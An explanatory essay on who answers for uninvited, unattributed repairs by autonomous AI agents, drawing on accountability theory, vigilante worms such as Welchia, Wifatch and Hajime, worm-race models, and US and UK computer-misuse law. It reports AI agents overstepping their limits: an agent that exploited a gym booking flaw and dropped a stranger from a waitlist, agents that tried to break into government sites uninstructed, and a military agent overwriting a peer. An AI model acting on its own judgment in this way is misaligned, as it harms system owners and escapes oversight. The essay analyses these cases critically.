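# Accountability for unattributed defensive interventions by autonomous agents

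## What counts as an unattributed defensive intervention

A defensive intervention is an action that changes a computer system to prevent or stop harm, such as removing malware or closing a security flaw. Most of this work is routine and done by the owner's staff or a paid contractor, and anyone who wants to know what happened can ask them. The case is harder when an AI agent does work that the owner never asked for and leaves no sign of who sent it. If the repair succeeded, it is not obvious that anything has gone wrong.

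In a hypothetical case, an AI agent finds that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a hospital's remote-access gateway, the machine through which staff log in from outside. The agent closes the flaw and removes a foothold, a small program that an intruder had left behind to get back in. It then disconnects without leaving a message. The intervention harms no one, but nobody knows who carried it out.

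The hospital is the affected owner, the party whose system the intervention changes. The agent is an autonomous defender, meaning that it chooses and carries out defensive interventions without a person approving each one. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its task. The operator doesn't have to be the developer of the underlying AI model, because a company can train a model that thousands of strangers then run for their own purposes.

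### Unattributed, unattributable, unacknowledged

The repair, as described so far, is unattributed because nobody has linked it, publicly or privately, to a responsible party. An investigation might still do so. Suppose the agent's traffic came from a rented server and the hosting company has the paying customer's name on file. A court order might be enough to identify the responsible party, but nobody has sought one, perhaps because nobody at the hospital has time to investigate a helpful act. Even a confession may not identify the person responsible. The operator of the agent "of unknown ownership" in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) later came forward, but anonymously.

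If the operator had instead rented the server under a false name and wiped it by 03:20, and the gateway overwrote its logs every night, the repair would be unattributable, meaning that no one could link it to a responsible party on the existing evidence. Calling a repair unattributable is a much stronger claim than calling it unattributed, and it is harder to support because it requires a survey of all the evidence and a reason why none of it is enough. The claim may also later stop being true, because new evidence, such as a confession two years later or a seized laptop, might make the repair attributable.

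In another version of the case, the agent's code closely resembles tools that security researchers have long associated with a particular government agency, and the agency declines to comment. The repair is then unacknowledged, meaning that a party is known or suspected to have made it but will not confirm this. The hospital may have a very good idea who made the repair but have nobody who will talk to it about what was done.

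People easily mistake "nobody knows who did it" for "nobody could know", and the mistake matters in practice because the two problems have different remedies. A competent investigator can find out who made an unattributed repair, but only records made beforehand help with an unattributable one. Neither remedy does much when an agency refuses to comment.

Attribution can mean linking an action to a machine, a person or a state. The hospital might know the server's address, and even work out which company's model the agent ran on, without knowing who the operator was.

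### Hidden from whom, and on whose machine

An agent that leaves no message can be hiding its intervention from the intruder or from the hospital. There are decent reasons to hide it from the intruder, who might otherwise disable the agent or switch to a second way in, but none of them justifies leaving the hospital uninformed a week later. If the intruder can read the hospital's email, a notice sent to the IT desk at 03:15 reaches both. That would justify telephoning instead or delaying the notice, but it is hard to see how it would justify never telling the hospital.

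It also matters who owns the machine the agent changed. If the hospital had installed the agent on its own gateway, it would be both the operator and the affected owner, and the missing message would be a defect for its IT department to raise with the supplier. In the example, the hospital has no contract with whoever runs the agent, had no prior contact with them, and did not consent.

Suppose instead that the agent had followed the foothold's connections back to the server that controlled it and deleted the intruder's files there. This is hacking back, which means entering an attacker's system, or one the attacker uses, without its owner's permission. Hacking back and uninvited repair are both forms of active defence. The term covers defensive measures that go beyond blocking and monitoring on one's own network, and here it means those that reach into other people's systems.

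The distinction between an attacker's machine and a bystander's is unclear in practice, because attackers so often work from hijacked computers, which might belong to a dental practice, for example. Military planners have the same difficulty. In *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019) point out that in a city, most of the computing devices around a military force belong to neutral civilians but may be controlled by the adversary.

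### What accountability requires

Whether the hospital has any cause for complaint depends on what accountability involves, and the word is often used loosely. Mark Bovens's 2007 article on European Union governance, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compares the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did to the forum. The forum can question that account and then judge it, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever receives the account, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament, a superior, or even a journalist.

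In the hospital case, the operator must first explain to the hospital or some authority what the agent changed and why. The forum must then be able to question the operator, for example about whether the agent opened patient files on its way in, or why it deleted the foothold when the police might have wanted a copy. Next, the forum judges the intervention, and may well approve of it. Finally, the judgement must be able to have consequences, such as a fine, an order to pay for damage, or just bad publicity.

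Bovens includes this last element, the possibility of consequences, in the definition, while noting that some scholars would stop at reporting, justifying and debating. The consequences need not be imposed, but if they aren't even possible, the actor is only volunteering information. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because ombudsmen can secure redress without formal power to punish, and partly because forums often judge actors favourably and even reward them. So the hospital might want to know the operator's name for a friendly reason, such as to offer thanks or a job.

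Two parts of the definition fit the example awkwardly. The first is the source of the obligation. Bovens was writing about officials and public bodies, who commonly owe an account because of the office they hold. A private operator who fixes a stranger's gateway holds no office, so the obligation must have another source, such as the law or the fact that the operator altered someone's property. The second is the identity of the actor, who for Bovens is an individual or an organisation. An AI agent can generate an explanation, perhaps a good one, but it cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, so the actor has to be the operator or, in some cases, the developer.

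When several parties contributed to an intervention, a forum faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, the difficulty outsiders have in working out who did what inside a complex organisation. One common response is to hold the organisation to account and let it determine which individuals were responsible. A hospital can do this with a security company, but the approach is little help when one person has assembled an agent from another company's model and a third party's software.

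### Which steps fail

Without the operator's name, most of the accountability relationship is lost, though not all of it. If the agent had left an unsigned text file listing every change it made, with reasons, the hospital would have possibly excellent information for judging the repair. But Bovens states explicitly that transparency does not amount to accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. The hospital would have nobody to ask about an entry that made no sense, or to bill if the fix turned out to have locked out the night pharmacist.

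A missing record causes a different problem. Suppose a security company telephones the hospital and admits that the agent was its own. The hospital now has someone to question and sue. But the agent worked alone and kept no log, so the company can only guess at what its software did, and the hospital cannot check the guess. No one can audit the intervention either, because an audit requires someone other than the actor to examine records the actor could not quietly change. Every step in the definition can still take place, but the resulting judgement is very unreliable.

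The owner may also know who the operator is and have a record of the action, yet still be unable to contest it. Suppose the operator is a foreign government's cyber agency that announces the repair, publishes a full log and answers the hospital's letters, but no court within the hospital's reach will hear a complaint. Contesting an action means objecting to it before someone with the power to stop it, reverse it or order compensation, and the hospital cannot do that. It can question the agency and receive explanations, but nothing it concludes can have any effect on the agency. The agency might still be accountable to its own parliament, but it is not accountable to the hospital whose machine it changed.

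These failures can all occur without bad motives. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, a positive quality in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which a forum can hold an actor to account. The operator in the hospital example might have the virtue, having built a careful agent and being willing to explain everything, but the mechanism would still be missing because no one knows whom to ask.

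### Why the question now concerns software

People were repairing other people's systems uninvited long before AI agents existed. An autonomous defender can make such repairs without anyone supervising it at the time. Military researchers were designing for this kind of autonomy years before AI models could do the work.

The most developed early plan came from IST-152, a NATO research group set up in 2016 and chaired by Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, Kott (2018) explains the group's reasoning through a scenario in which an enemy has got malware onto a computer inside a military vehicle. Jamming or radio silence has cut the vehicle off, so specialists elsewhere cannot help, and the soldiers nearby lack the skill and time. An agent already on the vehicle's computer therefore watches the network, finds the malware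 while staying concealed from it, and destroys or degrades it. The plan includes ways for a human controller to observe, direct and modify everything the agent does, but Kott concedes that "human control will often be impossible". He also concedes that the agent may break the computer it is defending, a risk to weigh against the death or destruction that the enemy might otherwise cause.

In this design, the agent may take destructive action only on the computer where it resides, and under rules of engagement. It may copy itself only between friendly machines, in exceptional, specified conditions. Because the agent never leaves authorised territory, Kott sets aside the old controversy over "good viruses", programs that spread from machine to machine to do good.

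A year later, De Lucia and colleagues worked through an imagined incident in which the limits already look looser. Their agent, Blue-17, suspects an intrusion and asks its command node for instructions, disguising the message as ordinary traffic. When no answer comes, it asks two fellow agents on other devices and waits. At twelve seconds it acts alone and isolates the suspected malware. At twenty-three seconds, one of the other agents replies with an invalid signature. Blue-17 concludes that an enemy has compromised that agent, and within about five seconds has disabled it and overwritten it with a copy of itself. The timings are illustrative, but the destructive action has moved to a second device based on one invalid signature, with no human involved.

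Even so, these agents hide from the enemy, not from their owner. The army owns both devices, and a human operator installed the agents. In De Lucia and colleagues' design, the agents store details of attacks and outcomes, then upload them to a central repository once communications recover. The stated purpose is to help other agents learn, though an auditor could presumably use the same data. On a stranger's gateway, the same agent would be just as able to hide and act alone, but it would have neither the owner's consent nor a command node to receive its report.

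In 2018 Kott judged such an agent to be beyond the AI of the day. The technical obstacles have since shrunk considerably. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven finalist teams built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025, corrected after publication) gives the final results. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real-world software. Together, the systems found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

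The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. Unlike in the hospital example, DARPA's procedure was to send the flaws to the software's maintainers to deal with. The contest also did not involve changing machines in use, where a bad patch can cut off the night shift. But the teams agreed to release all seven systems as open source, so people who don't follow DARPA's procedures can now write patches automatically too.

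The hospital repair also requires an agent to gain access to the system. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled compromised a well-secured simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and with no deliberately planted way in. An agent that can do this and also write patches has most of the capabilities needed for the 03:12 repair.

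### Whether it has happened

As of early December 2026, no publicly documented case is known of an AI agent repairing a stranger's system uninvited. The nearest case is described in Sharma (2026), *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user*. An Australian asked an agent, built with the OpenClaw software and running Anthropic's Claude model, to book a place in a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waitlist, which its user had never requested. The agent altered a stranger's system on its own initiative, but it exploited the flaw instead of closing it, and it is known whose agent it was.

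Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a New York Times account of at least four incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to break into government and university websites without instructions to do so. These incidents are not evidence that any agent has broken into someone else's system to help.

However, the lack of a documented repair is weaker evidence than it looks. Intrusions come to light because someone loses something or an alarm goes off. After a clean repair with no message, the hospital would have a working gateway, and staff would probably assume a colleague had patched it. The public record would look much the same whether such repairs never happened or happened every month.

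## When a repair can be said to have worked

The hospital's gateway was in better shape in the morning than at midnight, but that isn't enough to call the repair a success. "It worked" can mean at least four things: the threat is gone, it stays gone, nothing else broke, and the hospital is better off than if the agent had left the machine alone.

An engineer could confirm within an hour that a repair to a hospital's network has removed the intruders' foothold, but finding out whether it stays gone takes weeks. If the repair broke something, no one may notice until a pharmacist on the night shift tries to log in. It is hardest to judge whether the repair was better than doing nothing, because that depends on events that never happened. Without the repair, the intruders might have encrypted the patient records, or the IT desk might have installed the official patch before they could. A repair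 may also leave the system's owner worse off while helping other internet users.

For more than twenty years, people have been repairing strangers' machines without permission, so the tests can be applied to real cases. None of the six below involved AI, but most of the programs entered one machine after another without anyone approving each entry, as an autonomous defender would. All six were discovered, and repairs that nobody noticed may have gone better or worse. The same tests apply to clean-ups that a court has ordered.

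### Cures that did damage

In 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Somebody released a second worm, Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster if it was there, and downloaded Microsoft's patch to fix the flaw. Each copy of Welchia was programmed to delete itself on 1 January 2004 or after 120 days, whichever came first.

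Welchia was good at deleting Blaster but less good at keeping it out because, according to Microsoft, the patch did not always install. It also sent out so many test messages while looking for new machines that it clogged some networks. Krebs on Security (2017) reports that worms can scan so heavily that they knock out the devices they are trying to enter, and includes Welchia among its examples.

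In September 2003 the US State Department found Welchia on its network and shut the network down for nine hours to remove it. Staff treated the repair as another infection, which for them it was. The flaw that let Welchia into a machine would also have let Blaster in, so the department might have lost some of those hours anyway. Seltzer (2008), in *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea*, calls Welchia the most famous attempt at a worm that improves security, and counts the approach among the bad ideas that never die.

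BrickerBot, which appeared in April 2017, disabled insecure devices instead of patching them. Its author, who used the name Janit0r, was worried about Mirai, a botnet (a set of compromised computers that someone controls together) consisting largely of cameras and routers that still had their factory passwords. In 2016 attackers had used Mirai for some of the largest traffic floods on record. BrickerBot guessed a device's password, much as Mirai did, then corrupted its storage, deleted its files and cut it off from the internet.

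Destroying a camera removed the threat more reliably than the interventions in any of the other cases, because a dead camera cannot join a botnet, but it also left the owner without a working camera. Janit0r claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices. Outsiders directly observed much less. The security company Radware logged 1,895 attempts on a single decoy device over four days. Any message left on a device would have been erased with its files, so many owners probably assumed that the hardware had failed.

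Compared with doing nothing, the result was quite possibly better for the people those cameras would otherwise have attacked, but it was plainly worse for the owners, and Janit0r made that trade-off on their behalf.

### Repairs that wore off

Linux.Wifatch was far gentler. Symantec (2015), the security company that analysed it, first heard of it in 2014, when a researcher noticed strange processes running on his home router. Wifatch mostly got in through Telnet, an old remote-login service, by trying weak or default passwords. It then removed known malware, shut Telnet down and left a message in its place with advice to change the passwords and update the device's software. The copies passed updates to one another over a peer-to-peer network, with no central server.

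Symantec watched the Wifatch network for months, saw no attacks, and estimated its size at tens of thousands of devices, so the evidence of scale does not depend on the word of Wifatch's creators. Wifatch did have minor side effects. It could set Dahua video recorders to restart every week, which is a new fault in a security recorder. Symantec guessed that Wifatch could not properly defend these recorders, and that a restart would at least kill whatever malware was running.

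The repair was also easy to undo. Resetting the device removed Wifatch, and Symantec warned that the device might then become infected again. Owners could read Wifatch's message only by connecting through Telnet, which most home router owners never do.

The developers of Wifatch, who called themselves the White Team, came forward in October 2015 without giving their names. SecurityWeek's *Developers of Mysterious Wifatch Malware Come Forward* reports that they published the source code, which a Symantec researcher confirmed as genuine, and reworded the message to owners to make their purpose clearer. They admitted to feeling bad about using other people's devices, but argued that the bandwidth and electricity saved, the restarts avoided and the passwords not stolen should outweigh this use. That may be true, but they gave no figures, and it is hard to see how they could have had any.

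Three years later, a Russian-speaking server administrator called Alexey tried an even lighter intervention. Criminals were exploiting a flaw in routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik, mainly to plant scripts that mine cryptocurrency. MikroTik had released a patch in less than a day, according to INCIBE's *A cryptojacking campaign affects more than 200,000 MikroTik routers* (2018), but many owners had not installed it.

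ZDNet's *A mysterious grey-hat is patching people's outdated MikroTik routers* reports that Alexey said he logged in to unpatched routers and added firewall rules that blocked access from outside the local network. In comments on those rules, he explained the flaw and gave the address of a Telegram channel where owners could ask questions. He said he had done this to more than 100,000 routers. That number is his own claim, although Vumetric's *Cryptojackers Keep Hacking Unpatched MikroTik Routers* (2018) repeated it as fact.

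Of the six repairers, Alexey came closest to identifying himself to the owners. About 50 of them wrote to him, or one for every 2,000 routers. A few thanked him, but most were outraged. The other owners' silence doesn't show that they were satisfied, since hardly anyone reads the comments in a router's firewall settings. Some of the routers belonged to internet providers and sat in apartment blocks or on street poles. Blocking outside connections to these could well have locked out the provider's own engineers.

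Alexey's rule blocked outside connections but left the flaw in place, so the protection lasted only until somebody reset the router or deleted the rule. Until then, it was decent protection. When attackers found a new way into MikroTik routers in September 2026, ThaiCERT's *Attacks Detected Exploiting MikroTik Router Vulnerabilities to Gain Unauthenticated System Control* (2026) noted that home users with the default firewall, which works in much the same way, remained safe.

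But the 2018 flaw had let attackers copy a router's user database and decrypt its passwords, and a firewall rule does not change stolen passwords. MikroTik's advice, reproduced on the Russian technology site Habr, was to update the router, change the passwords and disable any scheduled task the owner could not identify. In 2021 the operators of a new botnet, Mēris, were still using the flaw to take over routers, according to BornCity's *MikroTik Security Advice (CVE-2018-14847)* (2021). It is unclear whether any of Alexey's routers were among them.

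Alexey's rule was very likely an improvement for a single router, but its effect on the internet as a whole is harder to find. The researcher Troy Mursch told ZDNet that more than 420,000 MikroTik routers showed signs of mining scripts, even though Alexey's clean-up was well under way.

The best evidence on how long such repairs last comes from Hajime, a worm that began infecting routers, cameras and recorders in 2016. When it infects a device, it blocks four ports, the numbered entry points through which other machines connect. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, 2019) tracked the worm's copies for four months in 2018. Usually about 40,000 were active at once. The number peaked at 95,746, 31 hours after the worm's author added a new way to infect devices.

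The median copy of Hajime lasted about five hours. Herwig and colleagues take this as a sign that devices often restart, lose Hajime and then catch it again. They could not verify this from outside, and it fits poorly with their finding that copies lasted less time in the United States than in Brazil or India, since earlier research had found that home routers restart far less often in rich countries. In late March 2018 Hajime's author gave its most common version a way to survive a restart, but in mid-April the median was still under seven hours.

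If restarts do explain the churn, the repair on a typical device lapsed several times a day, and the next worm to find the device then infected it. The four ports that Hajime blocked also include none of the ten it later used to get into MikroTik routers, so it apparently left those ten open on the routers it infected.

### Helper or intruder

An owner who does notice a repair will want to know whether a defender or an attacker made it, and the repair itself is poor evidence either way. Criminals who have taken over a router do not want rivals using it, so they have good reason to delete the rivals' malware and block further break-ins. Bontchev's *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, a paper from the days of floppy disks, mentions a virus called Den_Zuko that removed an older virus, Brain, and put itself in its place.

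In January 2020 several groups were breaking into Citrix NetScaler devices, which sit between an organisation's internal systems and the internet. Ballenthin and Madeley (2020), in *Vigilante Deploying Mitigation for Citrix NetScaler Vulnerability While Maintaining Backdoor*, describe one intruder who used the same flaw as the others but behaved oddly. The intruder killed and deleted a program with a name commonly used for cryptocurrency miners, and installed a new program, which the investigators named NOTROBIN.

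NOTROBIN deleted newly created files once a second from a folder where attackers were placing their scripts. It also checked another folder eight times a second and deleted any files carrying attack commands. This was an effective defence. On one device the investigators examined, several attackers had got in before 12 January, but NOTROBIN stopped more than a dozen attempts over the next three days. It may also have deleted legitimate files, because it would have removed any script an administrator had added to the first folder in the previous fortnight.

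However, NOTROBIN did not delete any file that carried a secret key. It also left the flaw open, so anyone who knew the key could still break into the device in the usual way. Ballenthin and Madeley recovered nearly 100 different keys and had not seen the same copy of the program at two clients. They suspected that the intruder was quietly collecting devices for a later campaign. If so, removing the miners was also self-interested, since a miner uses nearly all of a processor's capacity and might have led an administrator to investigate. When they wrote, they had not yet seen the intruder return.

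The intruder left the owners no message and hid the program, NOTROBIN, in a folder with a Citrix-looking name. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, told analysts how to hunt for it like any other trace of a break-in. The owners were probably better off with NOTROBIN than without it for those three days in January, but whether they stayed better off depended on what a stranger with the key decided to do.

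The evidence about Hajime is more reassuring, but the device's owner is no better placed to judge whether the repair worked. Herwig and colleagues never saw Hajime attack anyone. Its author left a signed message, "Just a white hat, securing some systems", which gave a purpose, but followed it with "Contact CLOSED", so owners could not ask questions. The author could also send new code to nearly every copy, usually at midnight UTC, when the copies checked for updates. Herwig and colleagues point out that the same channel could be used to launch a large, coordinated attack.

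A back door doesn't settle the matter either. Wifatch had several, yet the White Team, who wrote it, are the most convincing helpers of the six. The back doors accepted only commands signed with the team's cryptographic key, but the team admitted that somebody could steal it. They answered the question of whether owners should trust them with "Of course not, you should secure your device."

A careful owner who finds any of these programs has to assume it is malicious and pay someone to investigate. That cost counts against the repair, though leaving the machine unrepaired may cost the owner more.

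### A race between two worms

A repair worm can also fail by arriving late. Suppose that N machines share a flaw. A malicious worm holds M of them, a repair worm holds R, and the remaining S = N − M − R are still vulnerable but clean. Each copy of either worm probes at random and reaches β vulnerable machines an hour. Each worm locks the door behind it, so neither can enter a machine that the other holds. Only a fraction S/N of the machines a copy reaches are free to take, which gives

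dM/dt = βMS/N

dR/dt = βRS/N

Both populations therefore grow at the same percentage rate, βS/N, at every moment, so the ratio R/M never changes. Growth slows as clean machines run out, but it slows equally for both.

Suppose instead that there are 10,000 malicious copies and 100 repairing ones at the start. Both worms spread at the same rate, so when the malicious worm has 20,000 machines, the repair worm has 200. If a million machines have the flaw, the malicious worm ends up with about 990,100 of them and the repair worm with about 9,900, just under 1 per cent. If both worms started from a single copy and doubled every hour, the repair worm started between six and seven hours late, because a hundredfold lead takes between six and seven doublings.

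If the repair worm spreads twice as fast as the malicious worm, its population grows as the square of the malicious worm's, but the attacker still holds about 618,000 of the million machines and the repair worm about 382,000. Restarts do not change the ratio if they clear both worms equally often. A repair that survives restarts when the malware does not would hold a growing share of the machines over time, which may be why Hajime's author added that ability.

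The picture changes if the repair worm can enter machines that the malicious worm already holds. Every machine it does not yet have is then a target:

dR/dt = βR(S + M)/N

dM/dt = βMS/N − βRM/N

In this version the repair worm eventually takes over every machine. But it still starts from 100 copies, and with the same numbers the malicious worm first spreads to about 820,000 machines, after about ten hours. The repair worm needs about twenty hours to hold 99 per cent. By then the attackers have controlled most of the machines for hours, which may be long enough for their purposes.

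Whether a repairer can get in depends largely on whether the attackers have blocked access for others. Ankit Anubhav of NewSky Security told ZDNet that the groups abusing MikroTik routers were neither patching them nor closing ports, so anyone else could get in, as Alexey did. Welchia could enter machines that Blaster had already infected for much the same reason. Both would have had little success against an attacker who blocked access as carefully as the one behind NOTROBIN.

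In practice, rival worms do not compete for devices at equal speeds. Herwig and colleagues compared Hajime's and Mirai's attacks on a router flaw that both exploited. A router without the flaw treats the attack command as an internet address and tries to look it up, so some failed attacks reach the root servers of the internet's address system as queries. The team sampled a fifth of the traffic to one such server and counted 125 million attempts between late 2016 and April 2018. Hajime made 96.6 per cent of them and Mirai 3.3 per cent, although Mirai had started a month earlier.

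So a botnet that starts later can overtake an earlier one. But these figures are for attempted infections, not infected devices, and they cover only one flaw. Across all infection methods, Mirai still had about 100,000 devices in 2017, by another team's count, while Hajime usually had about 40,000 in early 2018.

The White Team was also racing Lizard Squad, a group that sold access to hijacked devices for traffic floods. Softpedia's *Lizard Squad Is Battling Some Unknown White Hats* reports mocking emails in which a member of the group boasted of 150,000 to 200,000 devices but seemed worried about the clean-up. That count is no more reliable than Alexey's figure, but the member's apparent worry may be informative.

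### The case against good viruses

Bontchev had described nearly all of these problems before any of the six repairs took place. He asked members of Virus-L, an online forum about computer viruses, why they disliked the idea of a beneficial virus, and sorted their answers into twelve objections.

Six of the objections to good viruses are technical. A virus writer loses control of the virus after releasing it. Anti-virus software cannot reliably tell a good virus from a bad one, and a false alarm does as much harm as a real infection. Copies of the virus use up memory and processing time. If the virus has a bug, nobody has a practical way to recall it. It can break programs that won't run once they have been modified. And a program that does not copy itself could do the same job with less risk.

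Four more objections are ethical or legal. The virus changes people's data without permission. It can void their right to technical support, as happened to a visually impaired lawyer who depended on software to enlarge text. His machine caught a fairly harmless virus, and the software's maker refused to help until he had removed the virus and reinstalled the software. An attacker can adapt a good virus to carry something harmful, and people who write malicious viruses can hide behind the good ones. The last two objections are psychological. Users lose trust in a machine they no longer control, and the word "virus" has a bad name. Bontchev regards these as misunderstandings to work around. He then examines the idea of a virus that hunts other viruses and finds that it fails on ten counts.

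Welchia by itself supports several of the technical objections. Wifatch and Hajime seem to be an improvement because their developers could fix bugs by sending signed updates to every copy, but the same channel can also deliver an attack. Addressing the objection about bugs in this way therefore strengthens the one about misuse.

Fred Cohen, who formally defined the computer virus, was the best-known defender of useful viruses. He proposed a maintenance virus that would delete temporary files across a network. It would enter only machines where the administrator had placed a particular file as an invitation, and copies that found too little work would die off. Bontchev credits him for the invitation but objects that the virus checked only the file's name, that anybody could alter the virus to do harm, and that an ordinary scheduled program on each machine would work just as well.

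Computerworld's *DEFCON* reports that a speaker at the DEF CON hacker conference argued that someone has to immunise the internet as a whole because most users do not keep their protection up to date. He added that people resisted the first smallpox and polio vaccines too. He was right about the users, as hundreds of thousands of MikroTik routers were running mining scripts months after the company had released a patch. His vaccine analogy is weaker, because doctors usually ask before they vaccinate, and where a government makes vaccination compulsory, the public knows which government is responsible.

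Much of Bontchev's list concerns copying, and an AI agent that enters one gateway and leaves need not copy itself. This avoids runaway spread and most of the wasted resources, but the unauthorised change, the voided support contract and the loss of trust remain. A later paper from the security company ESET applies the same list to code that states and police forces plant on a target's machine for their own benefit.

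Bontchev proposed a program that still copies itself but does nothing unless an administrator has published a signed request, which nobody could forge. The program proves its identity with a signature before it installs itself, and the administrator can order it to stop at any time. If it turns out to be harmful, the owner can prove which company supplied it. WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) observes that his case for spreading anti-virus updates automatically largely describes what the industry went on to do.

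The version that survived asks before acting. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *Benevolent Worms* (2008), thinks software that acts without asking is attractive because it spares its author the tedious work of persuading people to patch, and that this makes it a terrible idea. The White Team largely agreed. They wrote that truly ethical software would have a free licence and would ask before acting, and that by this standard Wifatch was "only half way there".

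## What the law allows private defenders to do

The White Team's test for ethical software, that it should ask before acting, is close to the legal test. A defensive intervention is authorised if the affected owner agrees to it or if the law permits it regardless. A hospital can agree by signing a contract with a security company, or by telling a stranger on the telephone to go ahead. The law gives its permission mostly to public authorities, for instance through a warrant. A defender with neither kind of permission is legally an intruder, even if the intervention makes the gateway work better.

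Only someone with rights over the machine can give permission. MikroTik made the routers that Alexey altered, but that did not entitle the company to give him access. Many companies permit outsiders to look for flaws in their websites and report them, but an outsider who also fixes a flaw has usually exceeded that permission. Thanking someone afterward doesn't count as permission, though it makes a complaint less likely.

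A good motive does not make up for a lack of permission. On New Year's Eve 2004 Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant in London, donated £30 to a tsunami appeal through its website. When no confirmation appeared, he worried that he had given his card details to a fake site, so he tested it by typing an address that would have led to folders closed to the public, which set off an alarm. The following October a court convicted him under the UK's Computer Misuse Act and fined him £400, though the judge expressed regret.

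Although it looks harsh that a good motive doesn't excuse unauthorised access, intruders can claim good motives too. For example, whoever installed NOTROBIN on other people's Citrix devices could have pointed out that it removed cryptocurrency miners. Motive still affects whether anyone prosecutes and how heavy the sentence is, and in rare emergencies it might support a defence of necessity.

### The hospital repair under American law

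The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code. It protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means nearly every machine on the internet.

The CFAA makes it an offence to intentionally access such a computer without authorisation and thereby obtain information from it. Reading information counts as obtaining it, even if nothing is copied. The agent entered the hospital's gateway without permission and must at least have read the list of files in which it found the foothold, which is probably enough to constitute the offence.

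A charge of causing damage would be harder to prove. The CFAA makes it an offence to send a program or command that intentionally causes damage without authorisation, and defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. The operator could argue that fixing a vulnerability restores a system's integrity. A prosecutor could answer that the agent deleted a file and changed settings without the owner's consent. If the fix locked out the night pharmacist, the prosecutor's case would be much stronger, because lesser versions of the offence require only that the intruder was reckless, or that the unauthorised entry caused both damage and loss.

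The hospital could also sue if it could identify someone to sue. A civil claim under the CFAA has to meet one of a few conditions, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year, or an actual or potential effect on someone's medical care. The cost of investigating counts as a loss, so a hospital that pays a forensics company $20,000 to investigate an intrusion has lost $20,000, even if it learns that the intruder meant to help.

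The agent cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to prove the operator's intent. This is easy if the operator told the agent to find and fix vulnerable hospital gateways. It is harder if the operator only told it to stop attacks on the operator's own company, and the agent decided to clean the hospital gateway they were coming from. In that case the operator never chose to enter the gateway and may not have known it existed. The same difficulty would arise with the agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waitlist. Congress wrote the CFAA for people who choose their own targets, and it is hard to apply when software chooses them.

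A federal prosecutor might also decline the case. In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, which it defined to include testing, investigating and correcting a flaw. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn mainly to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer. An operator who told nobody about the flaw, including the hospital and the gateway's manufacturer, would struggle to show that the information had made anyone else safer. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors or stop the hospital from suing.

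### The same repair under British law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is, if anything, stricter. Under section 1, it is an offence to make a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The attempt does not have to succeed or do any harm, and the intent does not have to concern a particular computer. An operator who sends an agent to repair whatever vulnerable gateways it finds can therefore commit the offence without having heard of the hospital. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

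Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or a program on it, or is reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years. Causing an act counts as doing it, so a person who acts through an agent can still commit the offence. Read literally, the section covers even the removal of the foothold, because the foothold was a program on the hospital's computer and the agent meant to stop it from working. The section makes no exception for malicious programs. A prosecutor seems very unlikely to rely on that reading alone, but a careless repair that disabled the gateway would fall within the section on any reading.

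Interventions that disrupt hospitals may fall under a more serious offence. Section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015, covers unauthorised acts that cause serious damage to human welfare, or a significant risk of it, where the person intended this or was reckless. Such damage includes disruption of health services. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life in the gravest cases. An operator who had not considered what else depended on the gateway could be found reckless.

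The Computer Misuse Act 1990, as Parliament passed it, has no defence for security work in the public interest. The CyberUp Campaign, an industry coalition, has lobbied for one that would depend on whether the likely benefits outweighed the likely harms and whether the person took reasonable steps to limit the risk, acted in good faith and was competent. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities within certain safeguards.

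Such a defence would help someone in Daniel Cuthbert's position but would do little for the operator in the hospital example, whose agent went well beyond finding the flaw and shared nothing. CyberUp's broader test might in principle cover a repair, but an operator whose agent kept no log would struggle to prove that it took care.

### Bills to legalise hacking back

In the United States, the best-known proposals to relax the law would change what private defenders may do to attackers' machines. Representative Tom Graves of Georgia introduced the most detailed of these, the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither version reached a House vote.

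The bill offered the victim of a persistent intrusion a defence against criminal charges under the CFAA for entering the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the continuing attack or study the attacker's methods. The victim first had to notify an FBI-led task force and wait for the FBI to acknowledge the notice. The notice had to describe the breach, the intended target, and the steps planned to preserve evidence and protect other people's computers. The acknowledgement did not amount to approval, but the victim could ask for the FBI's opinion of the plan through a voluntary pilot scheme.

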